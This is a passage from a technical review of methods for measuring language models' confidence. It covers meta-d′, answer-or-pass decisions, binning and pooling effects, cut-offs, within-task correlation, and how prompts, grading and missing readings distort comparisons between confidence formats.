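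A fixed threshold complicates comparisons between scales because changing the scale changes what counts as high confidence. Dai and Wang rescaled every reading to run from 0 to 1 and used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.9, a 95 on the 0–100 scale counts as high confidence, but only a 10 does on the 0–10 scale, and only a 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale. The same problem affects their test of a scale from 60 to 100, on which GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. A stated 95 on that scale becomes 0.875 after rescaling, which is below both thresholds.

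They also define *d′* from confidence in right and wrong answers rather than from a choice between two options, which GSM8K's arithmetic problems don't offer. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that on open questions this method derives both halves of the ratio from the same table, which forces the ratio towards 1.

Dividing each model's published meta-*d′* by its published meta-*d′*/*d′* ratio gives the *d′* used in that ratio. On the 0–100 scale, this *d′* is between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six main models, though their accuracies range from 68% to 81%. In a balanced two-choice task, an unbiased observer with those accuracies would have a *d′* between 0.94 and 1.76. The published ratio is therefore roughly meta-*d′* divided by 2, and it barely corrects for differences in accuracy between models.

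Dai and Wang may have used standard fitting software, since their description also includes a step from the fitted measure. If they used the printed formula, the advantage of the 0–20 scale could come from the thresholds. Comparing AUROC across scales on the same answers would be a better test, because AUROC uses every cut-off and so doesn't depend on where "high" begins.

#### When meta-d′ is useful

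Meta-d′ corrects for differences in task performance, which don't arise when two formats are compared on the same answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue for it because a model that is better at a task will tend to have a higher AUROC even if it is no better at judging its answers. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. On one task, detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's *d′* was more than twice that of the other models, but the differences in meta-d′/d′ were too small to be conclusive. Comparing raw AUROCs could have made GPT-5 look better at self-assessment when it was mainly better at finding the missing word.

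When one model states its confidence in the same answers in two formats, task performance is identical, so AUROC needs no such correction. For comparing models on open questions, Cacioli uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy. Four small models ranked in the same order on this measure as on the accuracy they gained by withholding low-confidence answers. With only four models, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

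### Inferring confidence from a pass

In the answer-or-pass format, the model itself decides which questions to answer. With payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence exceeds two thirds. A model that is 90% confident expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points from answering. Yet the Qwen2.5 models tested by Ghosh and colleagues passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90 or higher, which amounts to about 3,500 passes.

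If we take both readings at face value, each of those passes is inconsistent with the stated number. But questions with a stated 90 or higher made up 87% of the total, so the overall pass rate must have been between 23% and 36%, whatever the models did on the rest. The 26.8% figure therefore mostly reflects how often the models passed overall, and is weak evidence of whether they passed on the questions they found hardest.

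The passes may also be the more sensible of the two readings. Accuracy was 28% on the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three confidence signals, so answering everything would lose an average of 1.16 points per question. The inflated number would then be the problem, and a model that passed on only about a quarter of such questions would be passing too rarely.

Caution could produce the same pattern. A model may treat errors as worse than the payoffs imply and answer only when it is nearly certain, and its threshold may be gradual, with the pass rate falling slowly as confidence rises. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimated such a threshold for GPT-4o, measuring confidence with a recalibrated token score. The prompt set no payoffs but advised the model to err on the side of caution. GPT-4o passed half the time at 77% confidence,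 and the fitted curve implies that it would still pass about a third of the time at 90%. The model and prompt differ from those of Ghosh and colleagues, but a gradual threshold alone can evidently produce as many passes as they observed.

Those decisions also did little to screen out wrong answers. GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Given the reported AUROC of 0.90, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest token scores should give an accuracy of roughly 94%, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. Part of the gap may arise because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, and because some answers changed once the model could pass.

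A model may also ignore the payoffs, as Moon's small models largely ignored the stated threshold. Even for a larger model, the prompt's wording can determine whether the threshold has an effect. The threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma 3 27B, but 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma pass more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. By contrast, all three models that Servajean and Servajean tested shifted their choices in the right direction when the prompt described one kind of error as risky.

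Separating these explanations requires varying the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does this by stating a penalty λ for wrong answers in the prompt and changing nothing else. Penalties of 1, 2 and 9 put the threshold for answering at 50%, 67% and 90%. If a model passes equally often at all three, a pass doesn't show that its confidence is below the threshold. If it passes more as the penalty rises, but always more than its stated confidence justifies, it is cautious or its stated confidence is too high. Accuracy on the passed questions can help to tell which, but measuring it requires making the model answer those questions in a separate run.

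Comparing the two formats at matched coverage shows whether they pick out the same questions. If the model passes on 27% of the questions, the evaluator withholds the 27% with the lowest stated confidence and computes kappa between the passed and withheld sets. Most of the Qwen models' stated confidence values are 90 or higher, so many of the withheld questions would have to be chosen from among ties. The result would therefore be informative only for a model that spreads its values more widely.

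A high kappa wouldn't mean that either format is accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* showed models their own earlier answers and let them commit to the answer or abstain. It found that reported confidence tracked that decision more closely than whether the answer was right.

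## Pooling, binning and cut-offs

Before measuring agreement, researchers often average confidence readings in groups, merge question sets, or reduce each reading to "high" or "low". Any of these steps can change the result more than the choice of agreement coefficient does.

### Averaging within bins

In an early comparison, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models answer factual questions and add the word "certain" or "uncertain". They also gave each answer a token score based on the average log probability of its tokens. First they correlated the two measures question by question. Then they sorted the questions by token score, divided them into ten equal bins, and correlated the bins' average token scores with their shares of "certain" replies.

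| Model and question set | Spearman's rho, single questions | Spearman's rho, ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| GPT-Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT, children of named people | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-Instruct, parents of celebrities | 0.13 | 0.12 |

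ChatGPT's two figures on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, can describe the same relationship, even though they look contradictory. Because one format had only two values and ChatGPT said "uncertain" on 21% of the questions, rho over single questions couldn't have exceeded about 0.71. Scatter lowers it further, since some answers get "certain" and others "uncertain" even when their token scores are nearly the same.

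Averaging removes this scatter. If the share of "certain" replies rises evenly with the rank of the token score, a rho of 0.22 means that the share rises from about 65% in the lowest of the ten bins to 93% in the highest, in steps of 3 points. With 300 questions per bin, each share has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the ten shares will be in nearly the right order and their rho will be close to 0.95.

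More generally, averaging *n* questions leaves the trend alone and divides the variance of the scatter by *n*. For an even trend with a correlation of *r* over single questions, the correlation over bins is roughly

$$r_{\text{bins}}\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}$$

With 1,000 questions per bin, even a question-level correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.85 after binning. A high binned correlation may therefore be due mostly to the size of the data set.

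Binning doesn't always raise the correlation. GPT-Instruct's rho on celebrities' parents stayed at 0.12 after binning, although a steady trend of the same strength would have given about 0.8 with roughly 120 questions per bin. The share of "certain" replies probably didn't rise steadily there, but with only ten points, chance could also have affected the result.

Ni and colleagues used the bins to look for an overall trend. They relied on the single-question figures to conclude that models struggle to put their internal confidence into words. Those figures are also the relevant ones for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Such results aren't limited to older models or to this study. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.23 between stated confidence and the answer's average log probability, so the token score explained about 5% of the variation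 in stated confidence. The correlation was 0.29 when the model rated the same answers in a separate run.

A calibration curve requires grouping answers, because accuracy is a proportion and a single answer is only right or wrong. Agreement between two formats can be measured without grouping, since every question has a confidence reading from each format. Averaging repeated runs of the same question differs from grouping because it keeps different questions separate.

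### Merging easy and hard questions

Suppose two formats give these pairs of readings on four easy questions and four hard ones:

- easy: (0.9, 0.8), (0.8, 0.9), (0.9, 0.9), (0.8, 0.8)
- hard: (0.4, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4), (0.3, 0.3)

Within each set, the correlation is 0. An easy question with 0.9 in the first format is as likely to have 0.8 as 0.9 in the second. Over all eight questions, Pearson's *r* is 0.96 and Spearman's rho is 0.80. These correlations are high only because both formats give higher readings to the easy set.

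The total correlation has two parts. Let η² be the share of a format's variance that lies between the sets, *r*<sub>between</sub> the correlation of the set averages (weighted by the size of each set), and *r*<sub>within</sub> the correlation that remains after subtracting each set's average from its readings. Then

$$r=\eta_X\eta_Y\,r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

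In the example, η² is 0.96 for both formats, *r*<sub>between</sub> is 1 and *r*<sub>within</sub> is 0, so *r* is 0.96. The equation also holds for rho if we apply it to ranks.

The relation rearranges one that the sociologist Robinson published in 1950 in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Using the 1930 US census, he found a correlation of 0.203 between being Black and being illiterate among individuals. The correlation between the percentages for each group was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine larger regions. Grouping can also reverse the sign, as it did for the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate, which was 0.118 among individuals but −0.526 across states.

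Ghosh and colleagues found that recalibrating separately for each combination of model and question set raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and their classifier on activations from 0.086 to 0.83. The equation helps to explain this increase. Recalibration moves both signals' averages towards the accuracy in each combination, and accuracy varies widely. Across just five combinations, all using MATH problems, it ranged from 13% to 59%. If the averages match perfectly and the signals are unrelated within each combination, a pooled correlation of 0.83 requires only that differences between combinations account for 83% of each signal's variance.

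So 0.83 is not evidence that the two signals agree about individual questions. The raw 0.086 is probably closer to the agreement within combinations. Ghosh and colleagues trained each classifier to separate questions above its own combination's median from those below it, so its average reading should hardly vary between combinations. Differences in average stated confidence between combinations could then only lower the pooled figure.

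Zhang and colleagues also averaged the confidence scores from each format over all the questions in a setting (one model, one task and one prompt). These averages correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.135 for individual questions. The correlation was lower within each type of model, at 0.26 among base models and about zero among instruction-tuned ones. Instruction-tuned models had higher averages in both formats, which raises the correlation when the two types are pooled but doesn't help identify which of a single model's answers are doubtful.

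#### Pooled AUROC

Merging sets has the same effect when confidence is compared with correctness. Suppose two sets of equal size have accuracies of 80% and 40%, and a format gives 0.8 to every question in the first and 0.4 to every question in the second. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each set, because all the readings are tied. Over the merged sets it is 0.71, because when a right and a wrong answer come from different sets, the right one is usually from the easier set, where the readings are higher.

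When the pooled data contain many small groups, almost all the pairs behind a pooled AUROC compare items from different groups. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that attempted the same tasks several times. More than 99.93% of the pairs compared different combinations of model and task. A predictor that used only each combination's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but its AUROC within a combination was exactly 0.500.

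Pooling question sets can change which format looks better. Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, compared confidence scores on four question sets whose accuracies ranged from about 40% to over 80%. For the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, one form of stated confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, against 0.650 for a score based on the geometry of the model's reasoning steps. Averaged over the four sets, the AUROCs were 0.656 and 0.660. Stated confidence looked better in the pooled data because it was higher on the sets where the model did well.

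#### When merging hides agreement

Pooling data from different models can also hide agreement between formats. Suppose model A states confidences of 95 and 85 for two answers with token scores of 0.65 and 0.55, while model B states 75 and 65 for two answers with token scores of 0.95 and 0.85. Within each model, stated confidence and token score are perfectly correlated. Across all four answers, their correlation is −0.71 because the model that states higher confidences has lower token scores.

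*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, reports this reversal in real data. The correlation between a similarity measure and performance was 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 in three models but −0.18 when the study pooled them. In one data set in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), pooling made one correlation look too strong and another too weak. Controlling for language cut the first from 0.296 to 0.061 and moved the second from −0.009 to −0.127, so a researcher choosing by the pooled values would have kept the wrong predictor.

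Pooling stated confidence across models can mislead because models differ so much in the numbers they habitually give. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), average stated confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 across six leading models, and a stated confidence predicted which model had produced it much better than whether the answer was right. Scores fitted on separate parts of a data set may not share a scale either. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that one method's AUROC was 0.731 when averaged over such parts but 0.688 when they were pooled, a difference large enough for the method to lose first place on that data set.

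Merging question sets leaves some measures unchanged. In the easy-and-hard example, the mean absolute difference is 0.05 in each set and 0.05 overall, since the pooled value is the average over all questions. With fixed bins, merging can lower ECE below the sets' size-weighted average but cannot raise it above that average, because overconfidence in one set can cancel underconfidence in another. For example, a format that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0.20 on both a set with 90% accuracy and a set with 50% accuracy, but an ECE of zero on the two combined if they are equally large.

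### Cut-offs

A cut-off turns small differences into disagreements and can hide large ones. With a threshold of 0.5, readings of 0.48 and 0.52 fall on opposite sides, while 0.55 and 0.95 count as agreement. If two formats' readings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and we cut each format's readings at their median, 14% of the questions still land on opposite sides. At a correlation of 0.6, 30% do.

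A shared cut-off can also make the disagreement look one-sided. Ghosh and colleagues sorted 831 questions by whether recalibrated stated confidence and sampling agreement were above or below 0.5. On 90 questions stated confidence was low and sampling agreement high, which they call excessive hedging. Only 9 questions showed the opposite. Yet neither format was noticeably higher on average, since stated confidence minus sampling agreement had a mean of −0.006 and a median of −0.0004. The counts alone would give the misleading impression that the model's stated confidence is far too low.

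The counts differ because recalibrated stated confidence never passed 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Suppose stated confidence is 0.45 for every question in a combination, while sampling agreement is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7. Sampling agreement is then below stated confidence about as often as above it. But only the questions where sampling agreement exceeds 0.5 count as disagreements, and they all count as hedging.

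In any such table, subtracting one disagreement count from the other gives how many more questions one format places above the cut-off than the other. Here, 90 − 9 = 81, so sampling agreement was above 0.5 on 81 more questions than stated confidence was. The 10-to-1 ratio is not further evidence of modesty. If each format were cut at its own median, with no ties, the two disagreement counts would be equal regardless of how the model behaved.

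Merging the combinations made the table more misleading. All 90 hedging cases came from two combinations, and all 9 opposite cases came from a third. Question features such as digits or several named entities seemed to predict the kind of disagreement over the whole data set, but none of them predicted it significantly within a single combination.

Choosing a cut-off by how well it predicts correctness can also create disagreement between formats. Ni and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the token score so that "confident" matched right answers as often as possible on a separate set of questions. On Natural Questions, this cut-off classed 64% of ChatGPT's answers as uncertain, whereas ChatGPT's stated confidence was "uncertain" for 21%. The two formats therefore had to disagree on at least 43% of the questions, even if they had ranked the answers identically. The best cut-off also varied widely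 between question sets, so a value tuned on one set would create a different amount of disagreement on another.

### Estimating agreement within each task

The simplest remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each task and model, report all the values, and then average them. Averages of correlations usually go through Fisher's transformation, which makes their sampling error nearly independent of their size:

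$$z_j=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_j}{1-r_j}\qquad\qquad \bar z=\frac{\sum_j (n_j-3)\,z_j}{\sum_j (n_j-3)}\qquad\qquad \bar r=\frac{e^{2\bar z}-1}{e^{2\bar z}+1}$$

Here *r*<sub>j</sub> is the correlation on task *j* and *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of questions. Suppose three tasks of 103 questions each give correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The transformed values are 0.10, 0.31 and 1.10. Their average is 0.50, which transforms back to 0.46, compared with a plain average of 0.40. The spread matters more than the average here, because it is far too large to be chance and 0.46 alone would not describe any of the three tasks.

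If one format yields the same confidence for every item in a task, the correlation for that task is undefined, and the task drops out of the average. Researchers should report how many tasks they excluded for this reason, because excluding them makes the formats seem more informative than they are.

Another method estimates a single within-task correlation from all the data by subtracting each task's average in each format from its readings in that format, then correlating what is left. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives the equivalent calculation for psychology experiments in which each participant supplies several pairs of measurements. In its invented example with ten participants, the correlation is 0.96 within participants but only 0.13 between their averages, so correlating averages can hide agreement as well as create it. For the easy and hard questions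 above, the method gives a correlation of 0. An ordinary significance test on the adjusted readings would be slightly too optimistic because it doesn't account for the subtracted averages.

The method fits parallel lines, one per task. If the formats agree on some tasks and conflict on others, the result will be near zero, as it will be when they are unrelated everywhere or when one of them barely varies. A *multilevel model* can separate the first two cases by letting the slope differ between tasks. For question *i* in task *j*,

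$$y_{ij}=a_j+b_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)+c\,\bar x_j+e_{ij}$$

The slope *b*<sub>j</sub> describes agreement on individual questions within task *j*, and *c* describes agreement between task averages. In the easy-and-hard example, *b* is 0 in both sets and *c* is 1. The regression model treats the *a*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> as draws from a common distribution, which makes the estimates for small tasks more stable. But Bakdash and Marusich caution that such models need more data and are harder to specify and interpret. With only eight tasks, for instance, the variation in slopes will be poorly estimated. For a format with only two possible responses, such as answering or passing, a logistic model replaces the linear one.

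Plotting one point per question, with a separate colour and fitted line for each task or model, would expose most of these problems before any modelling. Stated confidence uses few values, so many points will coincide, but shifting each by a small random amount makes them visible. In the easy-and-hard example, the plot has two separate square clusters, so a correlation of 0.96 is a poor summary of the data.

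### When the aggregate is the right quantity

Some decisions concern whole tasks or models. A company deciding which of its 40 question types to send to a stronger model can compare average confidence per type, and should check whether two formats rank the types alike. The correct measure for this is *r*<sub>between</sub>, and the scatter among single questions is irrelevant.

The agent study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shows how much it matters what a prediction is used to decide. Under a fixed computing budget, allocating compute by task difficulty worked better than stopping runs that seemed to be failing. Stopping runs early was worthwhile only for predictors with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, and the early predictors in the study had 0.50 to 0.55.

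Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, make a similar distinction at a finer level, between comparing questions and comparing repeated responses to the same question. In five reasoning models, token-based certainty was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at picking the right response to a given question. They used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight their votes. Compared with always generating 256 responses, this method generated 82.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%.

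A useful rule is to control only for differences in difficulty that the user already knows about. Someone choosing which answers to check usually knows which task each came from, so agreement about which tasks are harder gives them no new information. They don't know which questions within a task are hard, so a format that reveals this is useful even if it can't distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question.

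In an aggregate comparison, the sample size is the number of tasks or models, regardless of how many questions go into each average. A correlation of 0.5 over eight tasks has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Averages can also differ for reasons unrelated to how a model expresses confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared larger models with smaller ones, and models with and without a "thinking" mode. Many of the calibration rankings reversed once it controlled for accuracy, and this happened with all three ways of eliciting confidence that it tested.

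## Holding the answer, prompt and grading fixed

Researchers apply pooling, binning and cut-offs to readings they have already collected. Changing the format can also affect what they collect, because it may alter the model's answer, the text before it, and which replies contain a usable reading. Readings from two formats may then differ for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Suppose a model answers "1869" with a confidence of 90 when it has to express its confidence as a number, but "1859" with a confidence of "about even" when it has to use words. These confidences are not necessarily inconsistent, because they are about different answers and the model may be right to doubt the second. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang put the same questions to five models under two prompts, only one of which included a request for a probability. The two answers differed on 59.5% of the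 questions, though some of these pairs will differ only in wording.

A badly placed confidence request can also stop a model from answering at all. Cacioli's ten-class verbal prompt told models to rate "the answer above", and most of them fell below 5% accuracy. This may be because it was a system prompt, with no answer above it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used nearly the same wording, but only after the model had answered, and included that answer in the prompt.

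### One answer for both readings and the label

In a comparison of formats, both confidence readings and the correctness label must refer to the same answer to the same question. The robustness measure in *Calibration Is Not Enough* similarly counts only replies that give the same answer.

Computing the token score of the data set's reference answer instead of the model's own breaks the rule. When Kim and Kang tested this, the token score's AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783 under the prompt that had produced the answers. The reference is much more likely to resemble the model's answer when that answer is right, so the reference's probability contains information about the grade.

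Confidence scores are also hard to interpret when a reply gives no answer. If a model writes "I don't know" and then states 90, the number may mean that it is 90% sure it doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) therefore computes calibration only for replies that give a definite answer.

A model's confidence in a fixed answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same MMLU answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, on average by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for words. Moving the answer between the user's message and the model's reply would therefore change the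 difference between words and P(True) by 0.11.

### The text before the answer

Kim and Kang's main experiment varied the text before the answer. They used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU), which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. One reply supplied both the answer and the stated confidence. Keeping these and the correctness label fixed, they computed the answer's token score, a geometric mean, in three contexts:

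- *Bare context*: the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the reply starts with the answer.
- *Answer slot*: the user's message is the question alone, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
- *Guess slot*: the user's message is the original prompt, which requests a guess and a probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The model had produced its answer here.

| Context | Average token score | ECE | AUROC |
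|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702.

The average ECE hardly varies because large changes in opposite directions cancel. In each setting, Kim and Kang measured the gap in ECE and in AUROC between stated confidence and the token score. Moving from the bare context to the Guess slot shifted the ECE gap by 0.287 on average, ignoring signs, compared with an average gap of 0.304 in the bare context. The AUROC gap shifted by 0.189, compared with 0.145 in the bare context. Under each metric, which of the two scores did better changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes in which the 95% intervals of both gaps exclude zero. The shifts were at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.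 Stated confidence is identical in all three contexts, so the shifts come entirely from the token score.

The token score's AUROC was higher in the Guess slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so the context changed their ranking. Rescaling the scores can change ECE even if the ranking stays the same.

Which context has the lower ECE depends largely on accuracy, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If accuracy is 30%, a score that averages 0.149 has an ECE of at least 15 points, and one that averages 0.732 has an ECE of at least 43. If accuracy is 70%, the minimums are 55 and 3 points. In Kim and Kang's data, the token score was better calibrated in the Guess slot in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%. The context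 with the lower ECE could therefore change on a harder set of questions.

#### Which part of the prompt matters

Kim and Kang also changed the prompt in steps. At first, stated confidence had an AUROC 0.134 higher than the token score. Moving "Answer:" into the reply widened that gap only to 0.153. Adding an instruction to give nothing but a short guess put the token score ahead by 0.019, and using the full confidence prompt put it ahead by 0.055.

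Asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. It lowered the token score's AUROC by 0.002 or 0.033, depending on the order of the edits. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that dropping the confidence request left accuracy unchanged on their eight classification tasks. Dropping it modestly changed the internal probabilities of base models, but not those of instruction-tuned ones.

A likely explanation is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which lowers the token score of a short answer. With an instruction to be brief, the token score depends less on wording and more on the choice of answer. Results from a multiple-choice version support this explanation. In that version, where even the bare prompt included an instruction to answer with a single letter, the AUROC gap shifted by only 0.043 on average, and which score was better never changed.

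The large shifts therefore depend on using a bare question as the baseline. From the short-guess prompt to the Guess slot, the average shift is only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the intervals don't support any flip.

The Guess slot also has an advantage because the model generated its answers there. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so an answer tends to get a high token score under the prompt that produced it. When Kim and Kang repeated the comparison with answers from the short-guess prompt, the shift from the bare context to the Guess slot fell to 0.181 in ECE and 0.161 in AUROC. This advantage can therefore explain part of the shift, but probably not most of it.

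### Grading rules and formulas

All but one of the other choices Kim and Kang varied had smaller effects. The table gives the average change in the gap between stated confidence and the token score.

| Choice | ECE, bare context | ECE, Guess slot | AUROC, bare context | AUROC, Guess slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match instead of lenient grading | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| First token's probability instead of the geometric mean | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
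| Another ECE estimator | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | – | – |

The lenient rule accepts an answer that contains a reference answer or is contained in one. Switching to exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39%, excluding TruthfulQA, where almost nothing matched exactly. In the bare context, the token score was usually below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so stricter grading brought accuracy closer to the token score and further from stated confidence. In the Guess slot, both scores were above accuracy, so both errors grew by about the same amount and the gap between them hardly changed.

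The formula for the token score can matter more than this table suggests. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on five benchmarks with five prompts each. They measured the probability of the chosen option's first token, both raw and rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid options add up to 1. The resulting ECEs differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, one model's was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the rescaled one.

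They also found a grading error large enough to hide any difference between formats. A prompt that requested reasoning before the answer lowered measured average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 80% to 14%, because the grader read only the first character of each reply, which now usually belonged to a word such as "The" or "Let". Adding a final step that made the models pick a letter brought accuracy back to 81%. With the faulty grader, a perfectly calibrated format would have looked overconfident by more than 60 percentage points.

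#### Errors in automatic grading

Even ordinary grading errors distort comparisons. Let *p* be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and *q* the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac{1}{2}+(p+q-1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When *p* and *q* are both 0.9, an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.84 and one of 0.69 falls to 0.65. The formats stay in the same order, but the AUROC of the best one drops the most.

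Ilia and Aziz (2026) found roughly this pattern in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* when they replaced human grades with automatic ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had the highest AUROC of seven confidence measures under human grading, at 0.92. With the more accurate automatic graders, its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while that of the worst measure fell by 0.07 from 0.69. Each comparison used only 100 answers, so luck may also have raised the score of whichever measure ranked first under human grading. Only 14 of the 61 papers they reviewed that relied on automatic grading had checked it against human judgments.

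Grading errors that depend on confidence are more serious, because they can favour one format. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives answer length as an example. Some graders based on word overlap favour short answers, and the product of token probabilities is also higher for short answers. When that product is the confidence score, its AUROC rises even if neither the score nor the grade has much to do with truth. Santilli and colleagues found that length affected language-model graders less, but a grader that uses the same model as the confidence measure may share its errors.

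#### The wording of a supplied answer

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted answers after "Guess:" and let the models fill in only the probability. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed in the data set. Across all four question sets, the standard form of a correct answer got only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, the wrong answer got 0.019 more than the alternative form of the correct one. If one format displays "USA" and another "United States of America", the difference in wording alone could make the stated confidences disagree.

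### When a reading is missing

A model may refuse to state its confidence, or reply in a form that the software can't read. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested Mistral-7B on SST-2 questions using the same confidence request with four wordings of the task. The model gave a readable confidence on 94% to 99% of questions with three of the wordings and on 0.2% with the fourth.

Confidence values are rarely missing at random. In Cacioli's data, the software failed to read a confidence for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy were 70%, only 68% of the answers with readable confidence would be right, and the model would look slightly more overconfident than it is.

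Suppose that in the ten-question example the model gives no word for Q7 and Q10, both of which it got wrong. On the remaining eight questions, the words and the numbers both have an AUROC of 0.79. The numbers have an AUROC of 0.69 on all ten questions, so comparing that with the words' 0.79 on eight would make the words seem better only because two questions were left out.

Matching the questions this way makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't recover the missing data. If the words are missing for Q9 and Q10 instead, the AUROC on the other eight questions is 0.92 for the words and 0.46 for the numbers, even though the two formats tie on all ten. A report of a matched comparison therefore needs to include the number of excluded questions and the model's accuracy on them.

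Filling the gaps with a fixed value can reward missing replies. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared three treatments for the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B:

| Treatment | ECE, NQ-open | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the replies with a reading | 0.436 | 0.661 |
| Use questions on which every method has enough readings | 0.423 | 0.665 |
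| Count a missing reading as 0 | 0.410 | 0.545 |

Counting missing readings as 0 makes the model look better on SimpleQA because most of its answers there are wrong, and a confidence of 0 in a wrong answer adds no error. The model was right on 6.6% of these questions, so this rule would have given it an ECE of 0.066 even if it had never stated a confidence. Xi and colleagues therefore use the common questions as their main check. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) assigns refusals a confidence of 25%, the chance level with four options, but many of those refusals were about copyright, so the 25% doesn't measure the model's uncertainty.

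#### Both readings on the same replies

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. They used only prompts for which at least 80% of the stated confidences were readable.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token score | ECE, stated confidence | Average stated confidence minus token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
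| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.490 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.466 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.337 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.253 |

Stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above the token score on the same replies, so missing readings can't explain the difference. The two formats were closest in Gemma-3-4B, but only because its token score was also badly overconfident, so the small gap would be a poor reason to trust either format. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference in ECE was typically near zero or negative.

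### Is a fixed answer artificial?

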